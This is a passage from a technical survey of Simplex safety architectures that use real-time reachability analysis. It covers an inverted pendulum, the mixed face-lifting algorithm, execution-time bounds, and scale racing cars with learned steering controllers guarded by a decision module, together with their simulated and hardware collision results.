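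At x = 0.9, a full push in the wrong direction takes the pendulum to 0.997. The fallback could still recover, but it would need 5.3 s, so the module rejects the command. Recovering from states close to the edge always takes a long time, so any finite horizon excludes some of them. Against the worst possible command, the module has to switch at 0.427 with the core region alone, at 0.727 with a horizon of 1 s and at 0.838 with a horizon of 2 s. An unlimited horizon could not raise the threshold above 0.902.

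Later work on other plants uses the same condition. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) start from a backup controller and a region engineers have verified in advance, and note that such regions are generally conservative. Their system may leave the region if the reachable set under the backup controller lies wholly inside it at some point within the prediction horizon. The backup controller then keeps the plant inside, so the calculation can stop at that point.

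### Mixed face-lifting

Existing reachability tools were designed for offline use, so Bak and colleagues wrote their own program, prioritizing speed over accuracy in long predictions. The program uses mixed face-lifting, which builds on a method that Thao Dang and Oded Maler published in 1998.

The program encloses all the states the plant might be in with a box, which is an interval for each variable. The pendulum has four variables, the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and rate of turning, so eight numbers describe the box, one for the position of each face. If every face moves so that no state can cross it, the box continues to contain every state the plant can reach.

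For example, suppose the rod's angle is between 0.10 and 0.12 radians, and the rod turns at between 0.2 and 0.3 radians per second for the next 0.1 s. The upper face moves at the highest rate and the lower face at the lowest, so the new interval runs from 0.12 to 0.15 radians. The lower face can safely move inwards because, even at the lowest rate, the angle reaches at least 0.12 radians.

However, the rates may change during the step. For example, if dx/dt = x and x starts between 1 and 1.1, the initial rate at the upper face is 1.1, which would move the face to 1.32 in 0.2 s. But the rate grows with x, so a state that starts at 1.1 reaches 1.1 × e^0.2, or about 1.344. A calculation that used only the initial rate at the face would miss this state, so it would not give an over-approximation.

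The program therefore bounds the rate over a neighbourhood of each face, a strip that covers everywhere the face might go during the step. It also has to cover how far the other variables might move in that time. For each new plant, the designer must supply a function that takes any box and returns the lowest and highest rate of each variable within it. The program then repeats four operations:

1. It finds the rate at each face and multiplies it by the desired step length. The result is an estimate of how far the face will move, which sets the width of the neighbourhood.
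2. It finds the bounds on the rate again, this time over the whole neighbourhood. If the estimated width has doubled, or a face that seemed to move inwards may in fact move outwards, it builds the neighbourhood again.
3. It calculates how soon the first face could leave its neighbourhood at the new rates.
4. It moves all the faces for that length of time and starts again from the new box.

For dx/dt = x and a desired step of 0.2 s, the upper face has an estimated width of 0.22, so its neighbourhood runs from 1.1 to 1.32. The highest rate there is 1.32, so the face could cross the neighbourhood in 0.167 s. The lower face moves at 1 and takes 0.2 s to cross its own neighbourhood. The program therefore moves both faces for 0.167 s, which gives the interval from 1.167 to 1.32. A second step covers the remaining 0.033 s and gives an interval from about 1.206 to 1.373. This interval contains the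 exact reachable set, which runs from about 1.221 to 1.344.

The second operation also limits the work. Because the program rebuilds any neighbourhood whose estimated width doubles, no face can cross its neighbourhood in less than half the desired step. A prediction of 1 s with a desired step of 0.1 s therefore takes at most 20 steps. The rebuilding must also end, because a rate with a finite upper limit can double only a finite number of times.

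The designer's function also handles saturation. On the simplified pendulum, the fallback follows one formula below 0.5 and another above it. For a box from 0.4 to 0.6, the function must cover both formulas and returns rates between −0.5 and −0.4. The program can therefore predict the motion of a saturated pendulum, which the linear analysis behind the ellipsoid could not.

The method is much less accurate when states rotate. Suppose two variables oscillate so that the state circles the origin at one radian per second, and the starting states fill a square centred there. The true set turns without growing, but the program can only use upright boxes, so at every step it has to enclose a slightly turned square in a larger upright one. The sides of the box grow by a factor of 2.7 in the first second and by more than 500 in a full turn, however short the steps are. This growth, called the wrapping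 effect, makes the method unsuitable for long predictions. Predictions stay short here because the program only has to follow the fallback until the plant is back inside the core region.

### Halving the step

Shorter steps do reduce the other source of error, the uncertainty about the rate within each neighbourhood. The calculation for dx/dt = x is simpler if each neighbourhood is exactly as wide as its face needs for one full step. In a step of length h, the lower face then moves from a to a(1 + h). The upper face starts at b and moves a distance w. The highest rate in its neighbourhood is b + w, so w = h(b + w), and the face ends at b/(1 − h). Starting from the interval between 1 and 1.1, the results after 0.2 s are:

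| Number of steps | Step length | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 1.200 to 1.375 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.210 to 1.358 |
| 4 | 0.05 s | 1.216 to 1.351 |
| 8 | 0.025 s | 1.218 to 1.347 |
| Exact set | | 1.221 to 1.344 |

Halving the step removes about half of the remaining error. Bak and colleagues use this to make the program an anytime algorithm, one that has a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. The program first computes the whole prediction with a long step, then keeps halving the step and recomputing until it has used up its computation budget, the time allowed for the whole calculation.

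The module can stop as soon as one pass stays clear of the unsafe states. Every pass over-approximates the reachable states, so that pass already proves the plant safe. Suppose the unsafe states in the example begin at 1.37. The box from the one-step pass ends at 1.375, which overlaps the unsafe states, so the module needs another pass. The box from the two-step pass ends at 1.358, which proves that the plant is safe. This box is still larger than the set of reachable states, but further passes could not change the conclusion.

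A failed pass is harder to interpret. If the unsafe states begin at 1.345, the first pass to succeed uses 32 steps. If they begin at 1.34, no pass can succeed, because the plant can actually reach them. After a few failed passes, the module can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects the command in both when the budget runs out. A smaller budget therefore makes the system more conservative but no less safe.

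Starting again with each new step length not quite doubles the number of steps. The passes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps take 63 steps in total, compared with 32 for a program that knew the right step length in advance.

For the pendulum, a successful pass must also end inside the core region. The module can test this by calculating xᵀPx at each of the four-dimensional box's 16 corners, because a box lies inside an ellipsoid whenever all its corners do.

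### How much the region grows

Bak and colleagues tested the method on a saturated inverted pendulum with four variables, for which the ellipsoid method had already provided a region. They divided the state space into a grid and counted the points in each method's region. The 2014 version of *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* reports a usable region 227 per cent larger than the ellipsoid method's. According to the simulations, the best possible improvement was 247 per cent.

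The first figure, "227% larger", could mean 3.27 or 2.27 times as large. The literal reading is 3.27, but the 2016 version of *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* says only that the region is over twice as large, which fits 2.27 better. On either reading, the method covers more than 90 per cent of the simulated best region if both percentages have the same baseline. The simulated region is only an estimate, because it leaves out the states between grid points and each simulation runs for a finite time.

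The gain is smaller along any single variable. Stretching a four-dimensional region by 23 per cent in every direction makes its volume 2.27 times as large, and stretching it by 34 per cent makes its volume about 3.27 times as large.

Counting states also doesn't measure how much longer the advanced controller stays in control. A controller that always keeps the rod nearly upright never approaches the ellipsoid's edge, so it gains nothing from a larger region. A larger region helps controllers that make large movements, for instance to move the cart quickly to a new position.

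### Running on small processors

For the 2016 version, Johnson and colleagues also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* calls this the first demonstration of real-time reachability computation for hybrid systems on embedded hardware.

The program's simplicity makes it suitable for such chips. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023), which uses the algorithm for racing cars, describes it as a standalone C package without recursion, dynamic data structures or sophisticated libraries. Recursion and dynamic data structures can make a program's memory use and running time hard to predict.

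Even so, a demonstration on a chip can't establish the worst-case execution time, the proven upper limit that designers need for a machine with strict deadlines. The anytime scheme doesn't provide this limit, because it runs until it is stopped and a designer can't tell in advance how many passes it will complete, if any.

In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) modified the algorithm to solve this problem. They show that a single factor can set both the precision of the calculation and the maximum number of times its main loop repeats. A designer can then work out the worst-case running time for each level of precision. The module could choose a precision that is certain to finish in the time left before its deadline, instead of starting with a coarse pass and refining it.

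The smallest bound Lübke and Schupp obtained was 32.861 ms, on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor. This fits into a 50 ms control period and leaves about 17 ms for other tasks on the same processor, but it is far too long for a pendulum like that of Nesti and colleagues, whose decision module ran every 2 ms. Ordinary runs may be much quicker, but a designer who needs a guarantee has to reserve the full time. Their study is a two-page work-in-progress paper, so it is better evidence that a bound is possible than of how low the bound could be.

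The calculation time also affects the prediction. If the module needs 33 ms to decide, the pendulum will have moved by the time the new command takes effect. The prediction therefore has to start from the states the pendulum could be in by then, which makes the initial box larger.

### What engineers have to trust

Moving the calculation online means that more of the system has to be correct. The decision module now needs a reachability program and, for each plant, a function that bounds the rates, rather than one line of arithmetic. If that function returns a rate that is too low, the box may no longer contain every state the plant can reach, and the module may accept a dangerous command without any sign of an error.

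Even when the mathematics behind such a program has been proved, its code can still contain errors. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues report in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* that researchers have formalised only parts of the reachability methods that use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes more flexible than boxes. No practical tool for these methods has yet been verified from beginning to end. Mixed face-lifting is simpler and so should be easier to verify, but its code needs the same scrutiny.

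Another way to reduce this burden is to avoid reachability analysis. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) proves the fallback safe with a barrier certificate, a function that defines a boundary the plant can't cross on its way to an unsafe state. The paper claims that its method scales better than designs that require reachability analysis, among which it lists the 2016 work by Johnson and colleagues. For mixed face-lifting, the main obstacle may be the size of the box rather than speed. Bak and colleagues report that the time to advance the box typically grows only in proportion to the number of variables, but with more variables there are more ways for the box to become too large to prove anything.

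The 2014 design also covered only one machine. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Johnson describes extending it to networks of interacting machines as a further research objective. One of the problems he raises is what happens if every machine in a group switches to its fallback at once.

For a single machine, recomputing the reachable set in every period allows the set of unsafe states to change from one period to the next, as long as the core region remains safe. The pendulum hardly needs this because its track is fixed, but it later allowed researchers to use the algorithm on a small car driving among obstacles.

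## Neural steering on a one-tenth-scale car among fixed obstacles

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used the reachability algorithm used for the pendulum to protect a car with learned steering. One of them, Taylor Johnson, had helped to develop the algorithm. The car was the F1/10, an open-source autonomous racing car at one-tenth scale. It had to drive round a racetrack without hitting the walls or, in half of the simulated runs, any of six traffic cones. The controllers had learned to drive on an empty track, but the decision module had a map of every wall and cone.

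### The car and its controllers

The module predicts the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model. This treats the car as if it had one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel, neither of which slides sideways. The state has four variables: the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. The inputs are the steering angle δ and the throttle u:

ẋ = v cos θ,
ẏ = v sin θ,
θ̇ = v tan δ / (l_f + l_r),
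v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h).

The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it points. In the third, l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear, 0.225 m each. At a steering angle of 34 degrees, the car therefore follows a circle of radius 0.67 m. In the last equation, the speed approaches a target, c_m(u − c_h), at a rate that depends on c_a.

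Musau and colleagues estimated the constants from test drives, separately for the simulated car and the real one. The value of c_a was 1.96 per second for the simulated car and 2.98 per second for the real one, so the simulated car closes 63 per cent of the gap to its target speed in 0.51 s and the real car does so in 0.34 s. The model matched further drives with a mean squared error of 0.003 for the simulated car and less than 0.001 for the real one. These errors are small, but they are averages, and computing a reachable set requires a bound on the largest error.

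Musau's (2022) dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, gives a fuller version of the model that includes the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. Musau sets this angle to zero on the grounds that it is small at low speeds, but in his formula it depends only on the steering angle, and it is about 19 degrees when the steering angle is 34 degrees. If the wheels do not slide, the simplified equations are exact for the midpoint of the rear axle. They are wrong only if the program treats (x, y) as the centre of mass, which is 22.5 cm further forward.

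The four learned controllers only steer, while a separate program holds the speed constant:

- The camera network computes a steering angle from images. It uses DAVE-2, a network design that other researchers had used to drive a full-size Lincoln, and has about 1.6 million parameters. It learned by imitation, from recordings of a conventional controller that kept the simulated car in the middle of the track.
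- The LiDAR imitation network learned from the same kind of recordings. Its input is nine distances measured by a LiDAR, or laser scanner, at angles from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 5,000 parameters.
- The Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) network has the same structure but learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The reward was the distance gained along the middle of the track.
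- The Augmented Random Search (ARS) controller pursued the same reward but is not a neural network. It multiplies 271 LiDAR distances by a single matrix of weights to get the steering angle.

The fallback is a gap-following controller called the disparity extender. It detects sudden jumps in the LiDAR distances, which mark the edges of obstacles, and widens each obstacle to allow for the car's width. It then steers towards the most open direction that remains. Musau and colleagues chose this controller because it is simple and good at avoiding collisions. They did not prove it safe, since their aim was to evaluate reachability as a switching rule.

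### One control period

The control period is 50 ms, and the decision module normally has a computation budget of 25 ms and a look-ahead horizon of 1 s. Musau and colleagues based the horizon on how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. Each period then goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a steering angle, and the car's odometry, which tracks its movement, supplies the current state.
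2. The module assumes that the car will hold the proposed steering angle and the throttle setting for the whole second. It computes the reachable set by mixed face-lifting, starting with ten steps of 0.1 s. Each step produces one box.
3. The module tests each box against the obstacles as soon as it has computed it. A bounding box represents each cone, and closely spaced points, each converted into a small box, represent the walls.
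4. If a reachable box overlaps an obstacle, the pass ends at once. The overlap may come only from over-approximation, so the program starts again with steps half as long.
5. The program continues until another pass would not fit into the budget or the steps become too short for numerically stable results. The learned controller drives if the reachable set is clear of every obstacle, and otherwise the fallback takes over.

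The wall test is valid only if the small boxes along the wall touch each other. If they don't, a narrow row of reachable boxes could pass between two wall boxes, and the module would accept a command that drives the car into the wall.

Halving the step doubles the number of boxes, so each complete pass should take about twice as long as the one before. To decide whether to start another pass, the program doubles the time of the current one, adds a margin, and stops if the result exceeds the time left.

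In Musau's dissertation, the program ran for an average of 15.1 ms and made about five passes when the LiDAR imitation network drove the simulated car at 0.5 m/s on a track without cones. If each pass takes exactly twice as long as the one before, the first took about 0.49 ms and the others took the times below.

| Pass | Step length | Boxes | Time for this pass | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
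| 1 | 100 ms | 10 | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 2 | 50 ms | 20 | 1.0 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 3 | 25 ms | 40 | 2.0 ms | 3.4 ms |
| 4 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 3.9 ms | 7.3 ms |
| 5 | 6.25 ms | 160 | 7.8 ms | 15.1 ms |
| 6 | 3.125 ms | 320 | 15.6 ms | 30.7 ms |

A sixth pass would exceed the 25 ms budget, so the program stops with 10 ms unused. With a 10 ms budget, it should stop after four passes, which take 7.3 ms. In the runs with that budget, it averaged 3.9 passes and 6.9 ms, so the doubling rule describes the program well.

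The same runs suggest that the program keeps refining its answer when it no longer needs to. With the 25 ms budget, the network drove 100 per cent of the time, so the module never rejected a command. It still made five passes per period, although one clear pass is enough.

The estimate is less reliable after a pass that ended early at an obstacle. Suppose a pass stops after a quarter of its boxes, and the next one, with smaller boxes, meets no obstacle and runs to the end. The second pass will take about eight times as long as the first, rather than twice as long. The program never abandons a pass to meet a deadline, because an unfinished check proves nothing, so a low estimate can make it miss the deadline.

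### Results in simulation

Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations of up to 60 seconds each, enough for about two laps at 1 m/s. They tested each of the four controllers at three speeds and with budgets of 10 and 25 ms, with and without cones, and ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the percentage of time each learned controller drove, first with cones and then without.

| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
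|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 78 / 94 | 54 / 79 | 38 / 53 |
| LiDAR imitation network | 83 / 99 | 61 / 95 | 33 / 44 |
| SAC network | 43 / 50 | 13 / 11 | 9 / 9 |
| ARS controller | 67 / 69 | 46 / 50 | 27 / 31 |

The two imitation controllers had learned to stay in the middle of the track. Without cones, they controlled the car most of the time at 1 m/s, the speed at which all four controllers had trained. The SAC network controlled it only 11 per cent of the time on the same empty track. Musau and colleagues explain that it had learned to finish laps as quickly as possible and took turns aggressively. A separate program fixed the speed, so the network could make faster progress mainly by taking a shorter line, which would bring the car close to the walls on the inside of bends. Adding cones made almost no difference to how often the network was in control, so the walls must have caused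 most of its alarms.

The shares fall at higher speeds partly because of how the check works. The look-ahead horizon is always 1 s, so the module checks 0.5 m of track at the lowest speed and 1.5 m at the highest. A car that holds a steering angle of 5 degrees for that second also moves farther sideways at higher speeds, about 2 cm at 0.5 m/s, 10 cm at 1 m/s and 22 cm at 1.5 m/s. A small steering correction that passes the check at low speed can therefore fail it at high speed.

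The shares also understate how many of the proposed commands were acceptable. After a switch, the fallback keeps control until the learned controller has proposed safe commands for 25 periods in a row (1.25 s). If one proposal in 20 failed at random, the learned controller would drive only about a quarter of the time. Real failures probably come in clusters, such as at bends, which would raise the learned controller's share. Even so, a share of 13 per cent doesn't mean that 87 per cent of the commands were unsafe, or show how many of the alarms were false.

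The car collided in 93 of the 1,440 runs, which Musau and colleagues describe as a 93.5 per cent success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. The study has no matching runs in which the learned controllers or the fallback drove alone, so it can't show how many collisions the decision module prevented, or whether the fallback would have done better by driving all the time.

Of the 93 collisions, 53 happened with the two imitation controllers at 1.5 m/s. About 22 per cent of the 240 runs with this combination ended in a collision, compared with 3.3 per cent of the other 1,200 runs. Musau and colleagues attribute the problem to the simulator's friction, which differs from the real car's and calls for a longer look-ahead horizon. They report that a longer horizon eliminated these collisions in later runs.

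### Results on the real car

The team then moved the controllers to a real F1/10 car without further training. They made five runs for each combination of controller, budget and speed, 80 in all, and had no collisions. The track had no cones because the laboratory was too small for them. The car drove only at 0.5 and 1 m/s, not at the speed where most of the simulated collisions had occurred. Even if the runs are independent and representative, 80 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate as high as 3.7 per cent.

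The fallback, a gap follower, drove for most of the time in the hardware runs. The learned controllers drove for between 9 and 26 per cent of the time on average. At 1 m/s, the camera network drove 79 per cent of the time on the empty simulated track but only about 10 per cent on the real one. The hardware runs are therefore mainly evidence about the gap follower, which nobody had verified.

The change of surroundings caused part of the drop. In simulation the walls were smooth and solid, but Musau describes real walls built from flexible vinyl duct hose, with ridges and occasional gaps. A controller trained on clean LiDAR readings could respond badly to these irregularities. The team considers the size of the track the main challenge, however. The simulated track was at least 2 m wide, while most of the real one was less than 1 m.

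The assumption that the car holds its command for a second is very restrictive on a narrow track. Suppose the car is in the middle of a straight track 1 m wide, driving parallel to the walls at 1 m/s, and its controller briefly commands full steering. Held for a second, the command would carry the car 62 cm sideways and into the wall, so the module rejects it, even though the car would move only 2 mm sideways in the 50 ms before the next command. The module can also reject a command to steer straight ahead just before a bend, because it predicts that the car will continue into the outer wall instead of turning.

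The program's timings on the car's computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, also reflect the frequent alarms. With the 25 ms budget, it made 6 to 9 passes per period on average, more than in simulation, but used only about 10 ms. Most passes ended early because a box touched a wall, and the program then kept halving the step, often down to the shortest allowed.

On the Jetson, the program missed at most 1.7 per cent of its deadlines with the 10 ms budget and 0.07 per cent with the 25 ms budget, or less than one per 60-second run with the larger budget. The deadline must be the computation budget rather than the end of the 50 ms control period, since the program missed deadlines in runs where its longest computation took about 11 ms. Most overruns were short enough to leave time for a command within the control period. In one set of runs, however, the longest computation averaged 31.6 ms with a standard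 deviation of 17.8 ms, so a few may have run past the end of the period.

In simulation, the program missed up to 4.7 per cent of its deadlines. Musau explains that the simulator ran on the same computer and the operating system often interrupted the reachability computation. The real car had less competing work because the team had moved the learned controllers to a separate machine. The camera network in particular needed too much of the Jetson's computing power. The measurements show that the decision module can run on a small onboard computer, but not that the whole system can.

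Musau's dissertation compares the program with 13 other tools for online reachability and monitoring and lists it as having a real-time guarantee. The program limits its own running time, but it ran on ordinary Linux, which does not enforce deadlines. Musau proposes using a real-time operating system instead. A late result is not necessarily dangerous if the motors keep the last accepted command, because the module has already checked that command over a one-second horizon.

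### A safe command and a recoverable state

If the one-second prediction shows no collision, the car will not hit a mapped obstacle within that second, provided it starts where the odometry places it, moves as the bicycle model predicts and holds the proposed command. This is not enough for a Simplex guarantee, which requires the next state to be recoverable.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes online reachability monitors that intervene if a predicted state is hazardous or if the system risks leaving the region from which the fallback can recover. The F1/10 car's module tests only for hazards. It predicts the car's motion under the proposed command for 20 periods and never predicts what the fallback would do, whereas the pendulum's module predicted motion under the proposed command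 for one period and then under the fallback until the pendulum was back in the core region.

Suppose a row of cones blocks a straight track 1 m wide, and a car 1.6 m away is driving towards it at 1.5 m/s. Suppose also that the car's fallback can steer but not brake. Treated as a point, the car would cover 1.5 m in the next second, so the module accepts a command to go straight. It accepts the command again one period later, when the gap is 1.525 m, and rejects it only at 1.45 m. The fallback then takes over, but the car needs a width of 1.33 m to turn round, so it will hit a wall or a cone whatever the fallback does. The collision was already unavoidable when the module first accepted the command, even though each accepted command was safe for the next second.

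The same check could support a real guarantee if the fallback kept the last accepted steering angle and braked. In the bicycle model, the steering angle alone determines the car's path, and the speed determines only how quickly the car moves along it. The braking car would therefore stay on a path that the module had already found to be clear. If it stopped before the end of that path, it would remain safe, because the obstacles don't move. With the constants for the simulated car and a target speed of zero, the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s is about 0.77 m. Even after one more period at full speed, the car would stop well within the 1.5 m that the module checked. However, such a car might stop often and have trouble starting again near a wall, whereas a gap follower can keep it moving.

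This calculation also gives some reason to doubt that friction fully explains the simulated collisions. If the constants hold during braking, a fallback that stopped the car would have had room to spare with the original horizon. The longer horizon may have helped because the gap follower needed more room to steer round an obstacle than the car needed to stop. Or the simulated tyres may have slid in a way the bicycle model omits. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

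In an inevitable collision state, no controller can avoid the crash, whereas a state that is unrecoverable for one fallback may be recoverable for another. For example, the simulated car is driving at 1.5 m/s straight towards a long wall, and its steering responds instantly. It can stop within 0.77 m by braking in a straight line. If it turns at 34 degrees without braking, it gets at most 0.67 m closer to the wall before it is driving parallel to it. Braking while turning reduces this distance to 0.61 m. At 0.7 m from the wall, a fallback that turns sharply can therefore avoid a crash, but one that brakes in a straight line can't. At less than 0.61 m, the car is in an inevitable collision state.

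Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their car can enter such states. They write that although the reachability algorithm "possesses provable guarantees, our architecture does not", because they verified neither the fallback nor the switching logic. The module does not check the fallback's commands, so the fallback could drive the car too close to a wall. Poor grip could do the same if the car stops or turns more slowly than the model predicts. Musau and colleagues mention two possible solutions, viability kernels and dynamic safety envelopes, which could help them design controllers with proven safety. They also note that the algorithm can account for uncertainty in the model if someone first measures it.

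After their experience on the narrow track, the researchers also wanted closed-loop reachability. The program would estimate the new commands that the learned controller would issue along the way, instead of assuming that it holds one command for a second. It could then accept a brief correction on a straight, or an approach to a bend where the car will turn in time. This would predict the car's motion under the learned controller more realistically, but a guarantee would still require predicting its motion under the fallback.

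Closed-loop reachability also needs a model of the sensors, because the learned controller's next command depends on the sensor readings at each predicted position. For the camera network, the program would have to compute the camera image from every position in a box of possible states. Musau and colleagues say it is not clear how to generate such images in a way that would give a useful reachable set.

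## The same car with moving opponents and an uncertain model

A car that stops on a clear path stays safe among fixed obstacles, but on a track with other cars, one of them can drive into it. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues extended their F1/10 experiments to races against other cars. They also measured how much less the learned controller drives when the car's model or position is uncertain.

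### Predicting the opponents

The decision module doesn't know what an opponent's controller will command next. The researchers assume that each opponent keeps its current velocity over the look-ahead horizon:

ẋ = v_x,
ẏ = v_y.

A bounding box represents the opponent's body, and the module receives the opponent's position and velocity. If both are exact, the box moves in a straight line without growing, but if they are intervals, it grows over time. Suppose the module knows an opponent's position to within 2 cm either way and its speed to between 0.45 and 0.55 m/s. After one second, the opponent is between 0.43 and 0.57 m from its estimated starting point, so the range of possible positions has grown from 4 to 14 cm.

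The module rejects a command if the car's reachable set overlaps an opponent's. Two upright boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap in both x and y, so each comparison is quick. Cars collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, so the module only needs to compare boxes for the same moment. For example, if a car moving at 1 m/s starts 0.8 m behind an opponent moving at 0.5 m/s, the gap after one second is still 0.3 m. A test that ignored time would reject the command because the car would have passed over the spot where the opponent started.

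### When an opponent swerves

The opponents in the experiments drove at 0.5 m/s and steered with the disparity extender, the gap follower from the single-car study, so they often changed direction. If an opponent has the F1/10 car's steering limit of 34 degrees, it can end up 18 cm to the side of its predicted position after one second. The module remeasures the opponent's velocity every 50 ms and corrects the prediction, so an error of this size matters mainly when the cars are close together.

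The error is much larger at racing speed. At 5 m/s, a car whose tyres can provide 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration can be 61 cm off its predicted line after half a second and 2.3 m off after one second. The researchers say the constant-velocity model works well at low speeds but higher speeds need a more sophisticated one.

In his dissertation, Musau tried the same model in simulated races at about 5 m/s. He used a planning controller instead of a Simplex system. The controller repeatedly planned a path through the space left free by the walls and the opponents' reachable sets. In two-car races without obstacles, it avoided collisions in 0 to 13 per cent of runs, depending on the track and the method of choosing a target point. A simple path follower avoided collisions in every run on two of the three tracks. The opponent model may not be the main cause of the planning controller's collisions,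 because in several settings the controller hardly moved before the collision, which suggests a fault in the planning itself.

A reachable set covers only the motions that the model allows, and a constant-velocity model doesn't allow an opponent to swerve. An opponent that suddenly turns in front of the car can therefore put it in an inevitable collision state. The researchers say that to avoid such states, a controller must account for the car's own dynamics, predict its surroundings and do both over an infinite horizon. They argue that reachability meets the first two requirements and that a long enough horizon reduces the remaining risk. But reachability meets the second only if the opponent's model includes whatever the opponent might do, and a longer horizon doesn't add swerves to a model that leaves them out.

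The obvious remedy is to let the opponent use any command within its physical limits. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) predicts the states of a surrounding vehicle in this way:

R_i = (A R_{i−1} ⊕ B U) ∩ X.

Here R_i is the set of possible states after i time steps, and U is the set of commands the other driver might give. The matrix A advances the previous states by one time step, B converts commands into changes of state, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Intersecting the result with X removes states that are not allowed, such as those with speeds above a limit.

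If U contains everything the opponent can do, the prediction covers a swerve but may leave the car no room to drive. An opponent that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could be 1 m to either side after one second, which would block a track 2 m wide. If U allows only 0.5 m/s², the opponent stays within 25 cm of its line over the same second, and the car may be able to pass. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates this smaller set from the vehicle's observed motion, without prior information about the vehicle. But a driver who has been steady so far may swerve harder than the estimate allows.

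On public roads, traffic rules can limit U. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a large language model, guarantees that the vehicle avoids collisions as long as other road users follow the assumed rules and models. Races have fewer such rules, and *FSDP* (2025), a method for planning overtaking manoeuvres, describes overtaking in F1TENTH races as unrestricted. It also warns that a sudden sideways move to avoid an opponent can make a racing car slide. The bicycle model leaves out sliding, so an emergency manoeuvre could invalidate the predictions for both the car and its opponent.

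### Collisions with and without Simplex

The researchers tested three controllers: the camera network from the single-car study, the path follower that the network had learned to imitate, and the gap follower. The path follower steers along the middle of the track and ignores obstacles. Each controller drove at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with and without fixed obstacles. The races had two or three cars in total, according to a footnote, although the tables label these numbers "Opponents".

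In one set of runs, the module only labelled each command safe or unsafe. In the other, it could also switch to the fallback. The researchers made five one-minute runs for each combination. For the runs with obstacles, the table gives the percentage that had a collision, first without Simplex and then with it.

| Controller | Cars | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
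| Path follower | 3 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Camera network | 2 | 20 / 20 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 80 |
| Camera network | 3 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gap follower | 2 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 |
| Gap follower | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Including the runs with no obstacles, 81 of the 180 runs without Simplex ended in a collision, compared with 22 of the 180 runs with it. Unlike the single-car study, this comparison shows that the module prevented collisions.

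The path follower benefited most, crashing in 34 of its 60 runs without Simplex and in none with it. With obstacles moving at 0.5 m/s, it crashed in all ten runs without Simplex, even though the module labelled about 97 per cent of its commands safe. With Simplex it had no collisions, and the module still labelled 94 per cent of its commands safe, so a few well-timed interventions were enough to prevent the crashes. Given 60 runs without a collision, the collision rate with Simplex could still be as high as 4.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a single setting, with only five runs, it could be as high as 45 per cent.

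For the camera network, collisions fell from 41 in 60 runs to 12, and all 12 happened in two-car races. In two-car races with obstacles, the network still crashed in 20 per cent of runs at the lowest speed and 80 per cent at the highest.

The gap follower did worse overall with Simplex, going from six collisions in 60 runs to ten. All ten happened in two-car races at 0.5 m/s. In those races, it crashed in every run with Simplex and in none without it, whether or not there were obstacles. The researchers write that collisions with both the network and the gap follower "meaningfully decreased", but their figures support this for the gap follower only at the higher speeds.

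They do not explain the ten collisions. One possible explanation is the fallback, a more cautious version of the same gap follower, which drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within 0.5 m. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so when the fallback takes over, an opponent behind the car gains on it by at least 20 cm every second and may run into it. Without Simplex, both cars would have travelled at about the same speed.

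This is only an inference, and the figures also fit other causes. In these runs the module labelled about 17.5 per cent of commands safe, with a standard deviation of at most 0.24 percentage points. This small spread suggests that the same event happened at the same time in every run. If the simulation continued after a crash and the module then rejected every command, that event came about ten seconds after the start. The starting positions or a fault in the simulator could have caused it. A slow fallback also does not explain why three-car races had no collisions with Simplex. The researchers published their simulation files, so others could replay these runs.

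The fallback can't always stop the car in time when an opponent changes course late. This may also help explain the network's remaining collisions, though the collision counts can't confirm it. At 1.5 m/s, the module should detect a fixed obstacle straight ahead from about 1.5 m away. With the simulated car's constants, the fallback would slow the car to less than 0.4 m/s before the obstacle was within 0.5 m, then stop it in about 0.2 m. But if an opponent turned across the track 0.6 m ahead and stopped there, the car could not brake in time, because it needs 0.77 m to stop from 1.5 m/s.

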